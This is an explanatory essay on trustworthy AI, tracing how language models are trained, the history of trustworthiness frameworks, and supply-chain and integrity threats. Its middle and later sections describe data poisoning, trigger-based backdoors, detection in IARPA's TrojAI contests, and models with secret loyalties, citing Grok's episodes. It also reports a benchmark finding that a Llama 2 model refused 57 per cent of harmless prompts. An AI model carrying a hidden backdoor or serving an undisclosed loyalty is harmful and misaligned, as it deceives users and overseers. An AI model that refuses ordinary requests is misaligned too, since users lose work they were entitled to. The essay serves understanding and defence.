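# Trustworthy AI and the training of language models: integrity, reliability, security and public trust

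## How a language model is trained, and whom its users have to trust

Governments, standards bodies and researchers call for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI systems that deserve the trust people place in them. Most people who work on the subject study finished systems, looking at questions such as whether a system treats people fairly or who is responsible for its mistakes. Some now study how the systems are made. This matters a good deal for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text and isn't written out by a programmer. Anyone who relies on a language model therefore relies, knowingly or not, on whoever supplied the text and ran the training.

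A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A chatbot writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and fairly standard software can run the model.

### A training run from start to finish

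The training pipeline covers every step from collecting the data to releasing the model. Commercial companies publish little about theirs, so the clearest examples come from open projects. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe one in unusual detail. They released the data, the code and partly trained versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. The largest has 32 billion weights. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, but their developers go through broadly the same stages.

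Training starts with text, which for Olmo 3 came from web pages, code repositories, Wikipedia, academic papers and other sources. Raw text is full of duplicates and junk. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers usually clean it. They give more weight to sources they already rate highly, such as Wikipedia and books, and remove repeated documents, which a model would otherwise tend to memorise. Ai2's crawler found 238 million academic PDFs, and 108 million remained after the team had extracted the text and removed duplicates, private information and low-quality files. The team used Gemma 3, a model from Google, to spot the private information. For web pages, a small program trained on samples of good and bad text scored each page for quality, so that the developers could drop poor pages and repeat the best ones up to seven times. A user of Olmo 3 therefore depends on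 the people who wrote the web pages, the staff who chose the samples, and Google.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing time. The training software ran about 5.5 trillion tokens through the 32-billion-weight model, adjusting the weights so that the model predicted each next token a little better. This took about nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. At this stage the user depends on the chip maker, the data centre's operator, and the developers of open software such as PyTorch, a free library that much of machine learning runs on.

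The team then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, with a lot of mathematics and code. The team's list of ingredients adds up to about 57 per cent synthetic material, mostly written or rewritten by other models. Some of this was step-by-step reasoning from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Finally, the team trained the model briefly on long documents. This completed the base model, which continues a text well but does not yet reliably answer questions.

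Developers get a language model to answer users by fine-tuning it on example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small model for Tamil, explains that training at this stage counts errors only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. Another company's model, which the Agaram developers call a teacher, wrote most of the replies in the examples they generated. Large companies also buy training data from specialist suppliers. Many developers, including Ai2, add a round of preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely.

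In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking it. Where no such check exists, developers often use another model to score the answers, and the new model learns to write the kind of answers that model rates highly.

During training, the software saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at a given moment. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first models in Ai2's series, lists more than 500 of them, one for every 1,000 training steps. A checkpoint lets a run restart after a crash, and outsiders can examine it if the developer shares it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers shared checkpoints from every major stage. To release a model, a company picks one checkpoint and either publishes it or keeps it on its own servers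 and sells access. If it sells access, users have to trust the company and its cloud provider to run the model the company says it is running.

About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first large Olmo 3 reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per chip-hour and excluding the earlier work of finding the training recipe.

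### One training step

All this training consists of one small operation, repeated. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, write it in its simplest form:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L(W(t); d)

W(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, and W(t+1) for the weights one step later. The letter d is the batch, the portion of data the model sees in this step. L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on that batch. In pretraining, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. ∇L is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and η, the learning rate, controls how far.

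Suppose a weight stands at 0.5 and its entry in the gradient is 2, so that raising the weight would make the loss worse. With a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest that the large Olmo 3 model reached in pretraining, the new value is 0.5 − 0.0006 × 2, or 0.4988. The software does this for all 32 billion weights at once. Each batch held about eight million tokens, so pretraining took well over 600,000 steps. (Real runs generally use a refinement of the rule that also takes earlier gradients into account.)

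The formula also shows roughly where someone could interfere with training. The data d comes from websites, data suppliers and other models. Staff choose L and η, and in reinforcement learning the judge's scores enter L. Open software running on rented chips computes the gradient. W(t) may be loaded from a checkpoint on disk, which someone else could have replaced. Because each step starts from the result of the previous one, an early change can persist to the end of training, although later steps may also remove it.

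### Suppliers behind the suppliers

Developers do not always know whom they depend on. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a tool that reads a model's public papers, code and data descriptions, lists the models and datasets that went into it, then does the same for each of those. They ran it on four exceptionally well-documented releases, including Olmo 3, and confirmed 1,060 dependencies from the sources, in chains up to eight links long. In a wider count of 1,654 dependencies, between 75 and 82 per cent of each model's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the model.

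One of the four was SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Its published description lists a collection of mathematical web pages as training data. A filter trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3 had selected those pages, but the description does not mention Llama. In several cases, Adhikesaven and colleagues found links that the original developers had not known about.

These figures are uncertain. About 28 per cent of the wider count consists of things, such as benchmarks, that influenced the developers' decisions but did not enter the training. The confirmation was also done by a language model. But the tool finds only what is publicly documented, so the true numbers are probably higher, and outsiders cannot count at all for closed commercial models.

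Software has chains of the same kind. Mercor is a start-up that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In 2026 it suffered a large data breach, which it linked to an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services (Biometric Update, *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*). According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), malicious code got into LiteLLM because its build process automatically installed a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security holes. The bad versions were available for only 40 minutes. The figure of 2,500 is a security firm's reconstruction of who was exposed, and nobody has independently confirmed it. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that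 attackers struck LiteLLM again in October, using a key that the project had accidentally exposed in May and never cancelled.

A chatbot user has no reason to have heard of any of these. The attackers in both cases wanted passwords, keys and data, and none of the three reports describes tampering with a model. But someone who can steal the keys to a company's systems may well be able to change what those systems contain.

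### Why nobody can read a model like a program

An instruction hidden in ordinary software sits somewhere in the code, so a reviewer can find the line, or compare today's version with yesterday's and see what changed. A model's weights cannot be checked this way. There are billions of them, no single one has a meaning that a reader could look up, and even a legitimate training step changes practically all of them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats this as the main difference between protecting AI and protecting other software, because a planted behaviour becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no altered line for a security tool to flag.

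Some alterations can still be detected. If an intruder sets a block of weights to zero, the zeros are visible in the file. If he adds random noise, the loss jumps compared with the last saved checkpoint. If he swaps the whole file for another, the checksum (a short fingerprint that software computes from a file) will no longer match. Researchers can also question a model at length and, to some extent, study its internals. A change is hard to detect when it entered the normal way, as training data, and did not affect the model's ordinary behaviour.

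Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, a prankster could add a few hundred conversations to a cookery assistant's fine-tuning data in which the user mentions a "blue teapot" and the reply ends with a pancake recipe. After training, the assistant would discuss soup and roast chicken normally, but would end its reply with a pancake recipe when a user mentioned a blue teapot.

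The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 150 out of 200 questions containing the phrase produce a pancake recipe, the rate is 75 per cent. Seddik and colleagues also report the rate without the trigger, which matters because it affects whether developers notice the attack. They would probably miss two pancake recipes in answers to 200 ordinary questions, but a hundred would lead them to look for the cause.

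Attackers can poison a model at several stages of training. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks through public web pages before pretraining, through fine-tuning examples, and through the human ratings that guide later training. In one attack on the ratings, the attacker reverses some of those in which people preferred the shorter of two answers, and the model becomes long-winded. Banerjee and Aarne point out that anyone can put up a web page but cannot be sure it will get through the filters. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can also look at the filters and write examples that get past them.

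### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it. For a model, this includes the weights, the training data and what users type. Integrity means data, code and weights are free of secret or unauthorised changes. Availability means the system works when people need it.

These are different kinds of failure, though one incident can involve all three. The Mercor breach was a failure of confidentiality, the blue teapot is a failure of integrity, and an attack that floods a data centre with traffic until the chatbot stops responding is a failure of availability. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention. An outage costs a company money at once, so companies protect availability without prompting, and the theft of weights has at least become a recognised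 problem. A backdoor, which is a failure of integrity, may do no harm until someone uses it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and trusted components

A woman who leaves her grandmother's ring in a bank vault trusts the bank, because she is willing to depend on it although she cannot watch the ring herself. Whether the bank is trustworthy depends on its locks, its guards and its manager's honesty, not on her opinion of it. People may trust a bank more or less than it deserves because of its appearance or reputation.

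Security engineers use the word "trusted" differently, which causes confusion. They call a component trusted if its failure can break the system's protection. The technician who services the lock on the vault is trusted in this sense, because if he leaves it open, the ring can be stolen however thick the door is. The term means only that the bank's security depends on him, whether or not he is reliable. A careful designer keeps the number of such people small.

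By that standard, a training run has many trusted components, few of which were chosen for their trustworthiness. Trivy was a trusted component for LiteLLM, and LiteLLM was one for Mercor. An engineer who can overwrite a checkpoint is one, and so is a model that judges answers during reinforcement learning. Someone who publishes web pages may be one too, even though a single page is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, a number one person could publish, were enough to plant a backdoor.

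## How trustworthy AI became a research agenda that covers training

Computer engineers were debating trustworthy networks and operating systems twenty years before chatbots became widely used. Many of them already cared about how a system was built, including who wrote it, which tools they used and who supplied its parts. Governments and standards bodies then applied the term "trustworthy" to AI and added fairness, transparency and human oversight, but wrote rather little about training. Training has returned to the subject mainly through work on backdoors.

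### Trustworthy computing before AI

By the mid-1990s, American banks, power companies and telephone networks depended on computer systems that few people had studied as a whole. Two defence agencies, DARPA and the National Security Agency, asked the US National Research Council what research would help. Schneider chaired the committee that responded with *Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 1999). The report defines a trustworthy system as one that does what people expect and nothing else, despite storms, human mistakes and hostile attacks. A payroll system that pays everyone correctly but also emails the salary list to a stranger is untrustworthy because it does something people don't expect.

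The committee put six properties under the heading: correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability. It wanted a new word because several of these already had their own specialists and government programmes. A specialist can improve one property at the expense of another. Blocking every login, for example, would keep the data confidential but make the system useless. Adding spare copies of a component makes a service more reliable but gives an attacker more places to break in. The committee thought that somebody should design the system as a whole, because that is how users judge it.

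The committee also required a trustworthy system to reinforce people's belief that it will keep behaving as expected. This makes public opinion part of the definition of trustworthiness, and later writers on AI have had trouble separating the two.

Parts of the committee's account would apply well to a language-model project. The committee observed that builders assemble systems from commercial components they neither control nor know in detail, and that testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain. Schneider added that all existing methods of assurance rest on the unrealistic assumption that designers know beforehand what correct behaviour is. Designers of a language model know this even less, because users can ask it anything. The committee judged it impractical to build in trustworthiness from the start in the large systems it studied, and recommended research on making trustworthy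 systems from untrustworthy components.

It did not expect the market to solve the problem. Buyers notice when a system keeps crashing, so vendors have a reason to make it reliable. But a break-in rarely stops anyone's work, a bank that announces one damages its own reputation, and break-ins often go unnoticed. When a US Defense Department agency tested military computers by attacking them, staff detected and reported only about one attack in 150.

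A Microsoft memo made the idea famous. In December 2001 Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, explained software vulnerabilities to Bill Gates at a two-hour meeting and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a book Howard had co-written. Gates had read it by the following Monday. In Microsoft's *celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), Howard recalls that Craig Mundie, another executive, then proposed four pillars for the company: security, privacy, reliability and business practices. On 15 January 2002 Gates sent Microsoft staff a memo that put "Trustworthy Computing" ahead of all their other work. He wrote that computing should become as available, reliable and secure as electricity. When staff had to choose between adding a feature and resolving a security issue, they should choose security, at every stage of development. Gates reported that one team had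 already checked the company's own programming tools for security problems.

Gates openly acknowledged that customers would not use Microsoft's new products unless they trusted them, and that this was the motive. In *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), a writer for The Register noted that Microsoft had made Gates's example of good work, a change to the Outlook email program, only after years of public humiliation, and suspected a public-relations smokescreen. *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), published on Schneier on Security, was more patient. It argued that trust has to be earned, and that progress towards trustworthiness is hard in a way that meeting a performance target is not, since customers can count new features but can't count the security holes that programmers avoided.

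In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to clarify the vocabulary. They preferred an older word, dependability, for the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, and they defined trust as accepted dependence. Dependability covered availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability, and security added confidentiality. They complained that other researchers kept causing confusion by giving old ideas new names, and trustworthiness was one of the terms they compared with dependability.

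Avižienis and colleagues' distinction between faults, errors and failures is useful for thinking about training. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure is incorrect service that reaches the user. A fault may lie dormant, as the "blue teapot" backdoor does until somebody types the phrase. That fault entered during development. Avižienis and colleagues treated development as a source of danger in its own right, listing developers who lack competence or mean harm, the software and hardware tools they use, and the production and test facilities. With data suppliers added, the list would also suit a training pipeline.

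They also defined a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Someone has to decide what is acceptable. Whoever wrote the specification decided this for a telephone exchange, but it became a political question for AI.

### Frameworks for AI

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and drew up seven requirements. An engineer from 1999 would have recognised two of them: technical robustness and safety, and privacy and data governance. The other five were human agency and oversight, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The group also warned that attackers might poison training data, and asked developers to test and document their datasets at each step.

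The international standards bodies ISO and IEC followed in 2020 with a technical report, TR 24028. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Like other technical reports, it surveys the field and sets no requirements for companies to meet.

The same year, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Miles Brundage and several dozen colleagues asked instead how outsiders could check a developer's claims. Companies had published plenty of principles by then, but outsiders had no way to hold them to any. For example, if a company said it had trained a model without using people's private messages, outsiders would need a way to find out whether this was true. Brundage and his colleagues proposed outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, logs of development steps, secure hardware, and precise measurement of the computing power a project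 used.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, mentions data poisoning as a common security concern, and advises developers to record where their training data came from. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI, which treats components and data from other suppliers as a separate risk.

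| Document | What trustworthiness comprises | What it has on development or training |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider, 1999 | Correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety, survivability | Design errors, unfamiliar commercial components, the limits of testing |
| Microsoft, 2002 | Availability, security, privacy | Security ahead of features at every stage; secure-coding courses for programmers |
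| Avižienis and colleagues, 2004 | Under the name of dependability and security: availability, reliability, safety, integrity, maintainability, confidentiality | Incompetent or malicious developers, tools, production and test facilities |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Human oversight; robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; fairness; social and environmental well-being; accountability | Warning about poisoned data; tests and documentation of datasets |
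| ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020 | Ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Data poisoning as a threat specific to AI |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | No list of properties; developers' claims that outsiders can check | Logs of development, secure hardware, measurement of computing power |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable; privacy-enhanced; fair | Data poisoning as a security concern; provenance of training data |

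The AI frameworks cover training, but only Brundage and his colleagues gave it much attention. A developer could work through the European or the American list in good faith, document its data, and test the finished system for bias and errors without asking whether someone had replaced a checkpoint during training.

The lists also mix different kinds of qualities, such as fairness, which depends mostly on the answers a model gives, and accountability, which belongs to the organisation that runs it. No single test could cover both, so researchers who wanted to measure trustworthiness began with what they could learn by typing questions into a model.

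### Benchmarks for finished language models

In 2023 Yang Liu and colleagues published *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey that divides trustworthiness into seven categories: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness. It lists poisoned training data as one item under robustness. Liu and colleagues also tested existing models on some of the subcategories by asking them questions and scoring the replies.

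*TrustLLM*, which Lichao Sun, Yue Huang and many colleagues published in January 2024, was a much larger exercise of this kind. The team tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Models that did well on these tests also tended to be more useful. Commercial models generally did better than open ones, although Meta's Llama 2 came close. Some models were too cautious. The smallest Llama 2 model, for example, refused 57 per cent of a set of harmless prompts.

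Trustworthiness and usefulness were correlated across 16 models, all now obsolete. The large companies could afford to work on both, which may explain most of the correlation. A model also needs some competence to pass a test of truthfulness. The result gives no reason to think that making a given model more trustworthy will make it more useful, and in the case of the refusals it made models less useful.

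Sun, Huang and colleagues had started with eight principles, but they left transparency and accountability out of the benchmark because they had no good way to measure them from a model's replies. These are the two that most concern training. The benchmark would also give practically the same scores to a clean model and a copy with the blue-teapot backdoor, since none of the test questions would contain the trigger.

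From 2025, more researchers studied the whole life cycle of a model. The survey of "full stack" safety by Wang, Zhang and colleagues covers data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne treated the integrity of the training process as a subject of its own.

### What the label does in a paper and in a budget

*PoTS* ("Proof-of-Training-Steps"), by Seddik and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 and is an example of how a technical paper uses the label "trustworthy". It opens with the claim that "ensuring secure and trustworthy training processes has become a major concern" now that language models have reached critical uses, and it lists "Trustworthy AI" among its keywords. The opening pages don't define "trustworthy", and the paper then turns to the much narrower problem of checking whether a trainer used the declared batch of data.

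Seddik and colleagues describe a check for this in which an auditor repeats part of a training step and compares the weights. They suggest that the auditor could be, for example, a team supervisor checking a developer on the same team, so the trust in question is an employer's trust in an employee. Insider threats are a real problem, and they name them as the main use of their method. But confirming that staff followed the training recipe doesn't show a supervisor whether the recipe was any good, and it gives the public no information.

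A paper about integrity can fairly use the name of the larger subject, because integrity has been on every list since 1999. The name also helps the paper find readers, reviewers and funding. But citing the paper as evidence that trustworthy training exists is misleading, because its evidence concerns only one property and comes from experiments on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights.

Funders have supported work described as "trustworthy" from the beginning. Schneider's committee addressed its recommendations to DARPA and the National Security Agency, which had paid for the study, and asked for more research funding. The US National Science Foundation later ran a grant programme called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. In January 2026 the Mozilla Foundation, best known for the Firefox browser, announced that it would use its reserves of about $1.4 billion to support "trustworthy AI".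 The start-ups in its alliance include one that helps companies comply with AI rules and another that makes tools for managing models. The term is broad enough to cover both of these as well as backdoor detection, which is convenient for funders and lets applicants work on a wide range of topics.

### TrojAI

The US intelligence agencies funded work on a more specific problem, the backdoors known as trojans. IARPA, their research agency, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) gave the final account of what the programme achieved in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

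IARPA decided at the outset to work on finished models, because an agency that buys or downloads a model usually cannot see the training data or pipeline and needs a way to examine the file it has. The programme mostly did not cover methods for finding poisoned examples in the training data.

The programme was a series of contests. NIST and other testers trained large numbers of models, some clean and some with a trojan, and kept the final test models hidden. Competing teams submitted software that examined each model and estimated the probability that it contained a trojan. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, games, malware detection and, after Meta released its Llama models in 2023, language models.

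The teams settled on two methods. In weight analysis, software looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has a collection of known clean and trojaned models for comparison. In large models, the trace of the trojan is lost among the other weights. In trigger inversion, the software searches for an input that would force the model into some suspicious behaviour. If a short, strange phrase causes the behaviour every time, it is probably a trigger. Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, though it needs much more computation.

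In a round on language models that began in April 2024, the best entries from four teams separated trojaned models from clean ones perfectly. Each scored 1.0 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. The round's rules allowed only trojans with an attack success rate above 95 per cent. When the testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less often, performance varied a great deal, and the worst result was roughly that of guessing.

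Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier round on question answering had better results, with the typical detector losing less than 0.05 when it faced weaker trojans. Still, an attacker may accept a trojan that works less often, because it takes fewer poisoned examples to plant. If thousands of people use a model, a trigger that works one time in three will succeed many times.

Detectors also raised many false alarms on clean models. A model trained on images in which most cows stand on grass may learn to label anything on grass a cow, and a detector can easily mistake this accidental shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. Because the teams had tuned their detectors to each round, the detectors were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training. A method that worked on images needed a lot of rework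 before it was useful on text.

In the last year the programme also held contests in removing trojans, because models are expensive to replace. The teams tried retraining, pruning suspicious parts of the network, and filtering the inputs. Some of these methods lowered the attack success rate while keeping most of the model's accuracy. None could guarantee a trojan-free model, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

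They also write that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. This is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores in the 2024 round without considering how limited that round was. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models above about seven billion weights, and it barely covered trojans that enter during fine-tuning. Nearly all the models people use today are outside that range.

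TrojAI was built to inspect finished models, but after six years Reese and colleagues recommended defences at every stage, from collecting data to monitoring a model in use, and checks on where each model came from. They based this on how hard inspection turned out to be. TrojAI did not test whether protecting the pipeline works any better.

### From "trustworthy" to "security"

The executive summary of the final account of TrojAI, dated January 2026, discusses security and national security but does not use the word "trustworthy". This omission may be part of a general change in official language, though that change is less consistent than it looks.

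In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

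Both names lost the word "safety", and neither had included "trustworthy". NIST's framework kept its trustworthy characteristics, although the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The European Union kept the word "trustworthy" and put it into law. The first article of its AI Act lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes.

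Official support in Washington and London shifted from work on fairness and social effects to work on attacks by criminals and foreign states. If anything, this helped research on training, because poisoned data, stolen weights and dishonest insiders are security problems under any government. But studying whether web data make a model unfair to Tamil speakers is also research on training, and the people who do it have more to lose from the change.

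### Objections to the label, and a defence

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European expert group and attacked its guidelines in a newspaper article as soon as they came out. He called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and described it as a story that industry had invented for its future customers. His main complaint was about how the group had handled the "red lines" he and a colleague had drafted, which were uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that select human targets autonomously. Members from industry objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines refer only to concerns. Metzinger called the result ethics washing, meaning a debate about ethics that companies use to delay regulation. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere at the time.

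Metzinger's conceptual point is weaker than his political one. People call a rope or a bridge trustworthy without misleading anyone. Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues argued similarly in *Keep trusting!* (2024) that trustworthiness in a machine need not copy trustworthiness in a friend. It could mean reliability together with features that people value, such as fairness and respect for their autonomy. But Metzinger is right that talk of trustworthy machines can draw attention away from the company that makes them.

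Jascha Bareis developed this point in a 2024 article on what he called the "trustification" of AI. In his account, people who trust an AI system are responding to a machine that seems almost like another person. At the same time, they depend on a network of programmers and platform companies, and on regulators to settle conflicts between values. They also rely on the stories that companies and politicians tell about all this. If Bareis is right, no property of the weights could by itself show whether trust is deserved, and securing a training run deals with only one part of the network.

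Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the drafters of the EU's AI Act had treated a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and had expected citizens to trust what the regulator accepts. Avižienis and colleagues had also defined dependability by acceptable failure, but they could leave the threshold to the customer's specification. A citizen whose benefits depend on an automated decision has not specified a threshold, and she may think the regulator accepted too much risk, or trust a bad system because it is certified. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public institutions and concluded that nobody can be confident the Act will produce trust, or that the trust will go to the systems that deserve it.

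This objection is the most damaging to the argument that secure training leads to public trust, because it applies even if every engineer works honestly.

The best defence of a broad term is still the one Schneider's committee gave in 1999, which is that specialists improve what they measure, sometimes at the expense of what they don't. In training, for example, an auditor checking a run needs to see the data, and if the data include medical notes or private messages, each additional person who sees them reduces confidentiality. Similarly, a filter that removes suspicious documents may also remove most of the text in a minority language. A team whose only goal was integrity would count both the audit and the filter as successes. A term that includes privacy and fairness at least gives team members a reason to object.

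This justifies using the word for an agenda, where it reminds people what else is at stake, but not for a result. An engineer can measure an attack success rate, or the share of a run's steps that an auditor has repeated, and it would be better if papers reported those measurements by name.

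## Integrity: freedom from secret or unauthorised changes

As Banerjee and Aarne use the term, a system has integrity if it is free of secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise its behaviour. An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake in the training data without permission has made an unauthorised change, but nobody would call the model compromised.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less capable or more expensive to run), from subversion, which makes it serve someone else. A rival commits sabotage by slashing a delivery van's tyres, and subversion by paying the driver to open the parcels and copy the letters while still delivering on time.

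Developers would probably notice severe sabotage quickly, because they test a model's abilities throughout training. Banerjee and Aarne think states have little reason to attempt it until AI becomes central to weapons. But the historical record may be misleading. Banerjee has pointed out that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, because victims are embarrassed and attackers keep it secret. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, showed operators normal readings during the attack. A careful saboteur of a language model would do only a little damage and let the developers blame their own training methods.

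How much damage a given amount of bad data does is the subject of work by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text of which a share ε was corrupt, and compared the two on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which shows how unsure a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 20, it is as unsure as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. If corruption raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, the damage, Δ, is 0.05. The results roughly followed this rule:

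Δ ≈ Cε^a

C and the exponent a are fitted to the experiments. If a were 2, cutting the corrupt share tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, because a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where a small move in any direction barely raises the loss. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. In an exactly solvable simplified model, the exponent falls below 1 when rare examples carry much of the information, so even a little corruption does disproportionate harm. This explanation is still a hypothesis for real language models.

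In all these cases the damage depends on what share of the data is corrupt. A thousandth of Olmo 3's main pretraining text would be about 5.5 billion tokens. An outsider would struggle to get that much corrupt text into a web crawl, but an insider might corrupt that much with one faulty script.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. A biased model leans the same way whenever a subject comes up, for example towards the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by asking many political questions, though it is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger, and advances the interests of a person, company or state across many situations, adapting its methods to each. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence to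 do this, but might soon.

Ranking backdoors, biased models and secret loyalties by sophistication obscures two separate differences between them. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* maps them on two axes, how wide a range of circumstances triggers the behaviour and how freely the model selects its actions. The blue-teapot backdoor is narrow on both. A biased model shows its bias on many questions but only ever does one thing, and a full secret loyalty is broad on both axes. According to the agenda, early work shows that narrow loyalties are feasible, but it is an open question whether anyone can build broad ones with current methods.

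### Hard cases

Suppose a stranger publishes poisoned text on his own website and a developer's crawler collects it. He was entitled to publish the text, and the developer chose to collect it. Nobody altered a file afterwards, so every checksum matches. Calling the change unauthorised because the developer didn't authorise the text's effect on the model would make nearly every flaw a failure of integrity, since no developer authorises a model's mistakes either. The stranger is an attacker because he hid his purpose, so this case falls under "secret" rather than "unauthorised". Banerjee and Aarne may have noticed this gap in the definition, because they ask that training data be free from secret or unauthorised modifications and then add that it should also be free from poisoning.

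Hidden purposes are common, though. A hotel chain might publish thousands of flattering pages in the hope that chatbots will recommend its rooms, without disclosing that purpose. Most people would still call this advertising. They would call it an attack if the pages made a chatbot claim that a rival hotel had bedbugs, because that would cause harm.

Integrity is harder to judge when an executive orders the change. If a chief executive tells three engineers to make the company's model favour his other businesses and to keep quiet about it, the change is authorised, because he has full authority over training. It can breach integrity only by being secret. But companies keep most of their training methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so "secret" must refer more narrowly to hiding whom the model serves from people who depend on it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable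 Threat* defines the problem in this way, as a model that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, and it names company executives among the possible beneficiaries.

Ordinary software has precedents, such as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran the emissions controls properly only when it recognised a laboratory test. The software was the company's own, not an intruder's, and the company hid this behaviour from regulators and buyers.

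Outsiders also have trouble finding out what a company authorised. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. This may well be true, but the public had no way to check. A company can make such claims more useful by writing down who has to approve a change and by letting nobody waive the rule alone. Under such a rule, the chief executive's secret order would also be unauthorised.

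*AIs with Secret Loyalties* also mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which users found looking up Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI said the model had no opinions of its own and so had searched for what the company or Musk thought. If so, nobody had ordered the behaviour or hidden it, and users could see the searches. The model would pass both tests in the definition, although the searches may have affected its answers in much the same way as a planted loyalty.

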